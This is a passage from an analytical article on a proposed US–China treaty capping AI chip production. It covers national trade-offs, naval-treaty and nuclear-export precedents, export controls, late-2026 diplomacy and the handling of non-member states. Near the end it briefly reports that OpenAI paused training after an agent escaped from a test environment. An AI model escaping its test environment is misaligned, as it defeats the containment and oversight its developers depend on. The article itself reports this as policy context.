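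Scientists would do worse, because they run climate models, simulate molecules and analyse telescope images on the same chips that train AI, and those chips count towards the limits whatever they are used for. A university with a cluster of more than sixteen H100-equivalents would have to declare it and perhaps move it. Under a cap, it would also have to outbid cloud companies for replacements. Governments could reserve part of the quota for science, but applicants would then have a reason to describe AI work as science.

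### What Washington and Beijing would give up

About 72 per cent of the AI computing power added since 2022 is in the United States, and about 10 per cent is in China. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would cede the American lead in AI and impose costs on industry and financial markets. The United States would also have to let an organisation in which China holds a veto inspect American data centres. In return, the United States would get inspectors in China, where it now has to estimate the number of chips from smuggling cases and customs records.

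China would have to accept limits on the chip industry it is building to escape American control. It would gain legal access to foreign chips, but it seems to want those less than it once did. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200 because they were trying to build their own chip industry, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He thought they were probably many years behind.

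A cap would limit the United States before it limited China. If the treaty allowed 9 million H100-equivalents a year and divided them in proportion to the chips each country already has, China would get a tenth, or 900,000. That is slightly more than the 880,000 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Huawei could therefore keep producing at that rate, while the American designers would have to cut their output by about three-quarters.

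But China plans to expand production. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. A proportional cap would forbid nearly all of that and keep China permanently at about a seventh of the American level. If the two countries divided the 9 million equally, China could nearly double its stock of about 5 million in the first year by buying from Nvidia, and the American lead would soon shrink. At least one of the two governments would probably consider any division unfair.

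Whether leaders find the exchange worthwhile depends mainly on how dangerous they believe AI is. A government that sees AI as a source of wealth and military power has little reason to trade a large lead for equality. If it believes that advanced AI could kill everyone, the lead is worth much less, because the winner would die too. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, the next competitor might need a couple of years. Each government therefore gains more time if the other stops too.

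### How the naval powers divided a cap

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is the best precedent for dividing a cap among rivals. It limited the United States and Britain to 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers each, Japan to 315,000, and France and Italy to 175,000 each. The five powers also agreed to build almost no new battleships for ten years.

In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan accepted a limit on battleship tonnage that was 60 per cent of the American one. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications in much of the western Pacific, which made Japan safer at home. American code-breakers had also read Japan's diplomatic messages and knew how low its negotiators would go. China might likewise accept a smaller chip quota in return for a concession in another area, such as access to chipmaking machines or an end to some sanctions.

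The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 stopped the race in battleships for more than a decade. Competition moved to cruisers, which were too small to count as battleships, and governments did not agree on limits to their total tonnage until 1930. Japanese officers resented the ratio that allowed Japan fewer battleships than Britain or the United States. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and the limits on battleships ended two years later. A cap on AI chips could similarly shift competition to substitutes, such as chips with less high-bandwidth memory or more research on algorithms.

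Chips are harder to control by treaty than battleships, which took years to build and were difficult to hide. A country that left a naval treaty therefore could not surprise the other members. Japan laid down the *Yamato*, its largest battleship, in 1937 and finished it four years later. By contrast, a state with 1 per cent of the world's AI chips would need about seven and a half months to carry out a training run ten times as large as any now known.

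The other difference is that battleships were a burden on taxpayers, so limits saved governments money, while AI chips earn enormous profits for their makers. Even in 1927, American shipbuilders paid a lobbyist, William Shearer, to work against further limits at a conference in Geneva. The conference failed, mainly because Britain and the United States disagreed about cruisers. Chip makers would have far more to spend on lobbying than the shipbuilders did.

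### Do export controls give leverage or destroy trust?

Supporters of export controls argue that the United States needs something to trade in negotiations with China. Shavit suggested in 2023 that the prospect of looser controls might persuade China to accept limits and inspections. If China could already buy all the chips it wanted, the United States would have to offer something else.

Events in 2026 weaken this argument as it applies to finished chips. Chinese companies showed little interest in the H200, and Nvidia's revenue forecast for the following quarter assumes no sales of data-centre computing products to China, according to secwatch.observer. Beijing had also discouraged purchases of the slower H20. China is therefore unlikely to sign a treaty to get more of these chips, although Nvidia's much faster Blackwell chips might be more tempting.

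HBM and chipmaking machines would be better offers, because Chinese firms badly need both. EUV machines would be Washington's most valuable offer, but they would also do the most to undermine the limits, because China could use them to make its own AI chips for many years, even after leaving the treaty. Washington could instead offer monitored quantities of HBM, since suppliers could stop deliveries if China cheated. That offer will lose value as Chinese HBM production grows, perhaps by 2028 if the forecasts for CXMT are right.

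Controls also give leverage only if the president has the power to relax them, and the AI Overwatch Act would take away much of that power. In September, Senate Democratic leader Charles Schumer accused President Trump of having "negotiated away our export controls", according to Roll Call. A president who offered China chips in exchange for inspections would face the same accusation.

The argument that export controls destroy trust starts with China, against which the United States has repeatedly tightened them since 2022. China's government said that the bills before Congress and similar measures "would severely undermine the international economic and trade order". China could see a treaty that keeps an American veto over chipmaking machines as the same policy with inspections added. Each new control also gives China another reason to build its own chip industry, and a larger Chinese industry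 means more factories to inspect.

Export controls need not prevent a treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union signed several arms agreements, including the INF Treaty of 1987, while CoCom, the West's Cold War export-control committee, was operating from 1949 to 1994. But those agreements limited weapons rather than the technology CoCom restricted, so negotiators never had to ask the Soviet Union to accept limits on the same goods that the West was refusing to sell it.

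CoCom probably slowed Soviet computing and electronics, but some companies evaded it. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway used false export papers to sell the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines that could make quieter submarine propellers. Western governments learned of the sale only after an insider reported it. CoCom also did nothing to limit what its own members built. Once the Soviet threat had gone, its members replaced it with the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which no country can veto another's sales.

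Recent diplomacy suggests that the distrust is real but has not stopped the two governments from talking. The US Commerce Department announced its rule on remote access three days before Trump met President Xi Jinping in November 2026, and the rule took effect on the day of the meeting. The two men still met and agreed to something on AI. This is modest evidence, because nothing they agreed to would require China to depend on an American promise.

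### Where politics stood in late 2026

American politics on AI moved quickly but without a clear direction. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had argued that the world should be able to slow or temporarily halt frontier AI if necessary (Transformer, *The best AI bill yet may not get far*). In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged companies to improve their models more slowly. He also wanted democracies to coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible" (quoted in Ferguson, *AIpocalypse Now*, 2026). Trump responded by calling AI safety concerns a "hoax" (TechSpot, *Trump calls AI safety concerns a "hoax"*, 2026).

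Xi visited Washington later that month and urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but the summit produced no major breakthroughs (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). They also agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

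Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump said they had agreed to "joint guardrails" for AI, and Bessent said in an interview that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use it. China's own account is short and adds little detail, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a LessWrong post. Requiring human involvement in military decisions does not limit how many chips either country makes or buys. In the same interview, Bessent said American companies had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The presidents were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

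Chinese officials have sent mixed signals about AI risk. In September, Beijing dismissed American warnings of human extinction as "fearmongering" and seemed more worried that people would use AI to damage society, according to *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), a Straits Times opinion article. But the same week, AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the same risks, including loss of human control.

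Then, in mid-November, the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi* warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI whose aims conflict with what people expect of it, and that such AI might endanger humanity's survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, says no Chinese outlet this authoritative has used stronger language on the subject. The article does not call for slowing down, and some readers take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. The article matters mostly because it makes the subject safer for Chinese officials to raise. A Chinese negotiator could now cite a Party journal, rather than an American company, for the claim that AI might threaten everyone.

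On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, went further than either government. They proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that their post doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

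The proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* concerns models and would let companies keep buying chips. The post also calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". This position fits the company's interests, because an agreed limit would stop competitors from racing ahead while OpenAI used its growing supply of chips to serve more customers. But OpenAI also says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a test environment.

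So far, the two governments have discussed incidents, military decisions and unspecified guardrails. The United States restricts who may buy AI chips, and China discourages its companies from buying some American ones, but both countries want to make more chips. Even the bill on chips that report their own location, which would hardly reduce sales, faces strong opposition. According to Roll Call, industry groups representing the main AI companies and suppliers have lobbied hard against it and other bills, with Anthropic a notable exception. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for their treaty did not exist. They suggested beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures, and the incident channel is a small step of that kind.

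### States that stay out

An agreement between the United States and China alone would leave out about 18 per cent of the world's AI computing power, or roughly 9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. Just over 1 per cent of those, 100,000 H100-equivalents, could repeat Grok 4's training run in about two months. The MIRI Technical Governance Team therefore considers it vital that every country with a very large number of advanced chips join. It expects most to do so because they depend heavily on trade with the United States, China or both.

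Even a harmless country outside the treaty would cause problems for members. They would have to pay to monitor it, its companies could undercut those that bear the treaty's costs, and a few researchers who moved there could take valuable knowledge with them. A member might also hide a project there.

The coalition could refuse to sell outsiders chips, chipmaking machines, some raw materials and unsupervised use of its data centres. Outsiders could then not replace their existing chips as they wore out. This would be very effective against a country with few chips and no chip factories, because a new chip industry takes a decade or more to build, but it would take years to affect a country that already had a large stock of chips.

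MIRI would also have members forbid their citizens and companies to help banned research anywhere, whether by funding, hosting, teaching or publishing it. Researchers who moved abroad to continue such work would risk arrest. The ban on teaching and publishing would be hard to enforce in countries that strongly protect free speech, and the coalition would have to decide what counts as help.

To attract members, the coalition could offer technical assistance and supervised use of its computing clusters for approved purposes. Richer members would pay more of the cost of monitoring. MIRI also proposes funding safer jobs for former AI developers, so outsiders would have to pay more to hire them. The package would be a good offer for a poor country with no chips of its own, but a country that wants to develop its own AI would be giving up that ambition for access that others could withdraw.

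Members could start with trade sanctions, banning imports of AI services from countries outside the treaty. A developer there could then not sell to customers in the United States or China, which together produce more than two-fifths of the world's economic output. This would deter a company that needed to earn back the cost of its chips, but would do much less to deter a government that wanted AI for its armed forces. MIRI suggests wider economic sanctions and visa bans for governments that resist, followed by cyberattacks and the seizure or disabling of hardware if a country moved towards superintelligence.

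MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world can respond, but they are not reassuring. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, tested a nuclear weapon in 2006 and has kept its arsenal despite heavy sanctions. Economic pressure takes years, which is too slow to stop a large training run that takes months. Sabotage is faster, but using it against a nuclear-armed country such as Russia could start a war. The coalition would be safer keeping chips out of such a country than relying on punishing it later.

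The Nuclear Suppliers Group shows that sellers can coordinate export controls well. It formed after India tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The group now has 48 members, including China since 2004, which set nuclear export guidelines by consensus and apply them through their own laws. Since 1992 they have generally refused to sell reactors and fuel to countries without nuclear weapons unless those countries place all their nuclear sites under international inspection.

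These rules made nuclear weapons slower and more expensive to acquire, and far fewer countries have them than many experts feared in the 1960s. But the rules did not stop determined buyers. A network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan bought parts from companies in several countries and sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Governments did not break it up until 2004. Fewer companies make high-end AI chips than centrifuge parts, but smugglers have already moved several hundred thousand H100-equivalents into China.

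The group also made an exception for India in 2008, under pressure from the United States, its most powerful member, which wanted India as a partner. It allowed nuclear trade with India even though India had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and still had military sites closed to inspectors. A chip coalition would face similar requests from friendly countries that wanted chips without full inspection. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, China and the United States could each veto exceptions for the other's partners. They might also swap exceptions, and each swap would leave more chips unmonitored.
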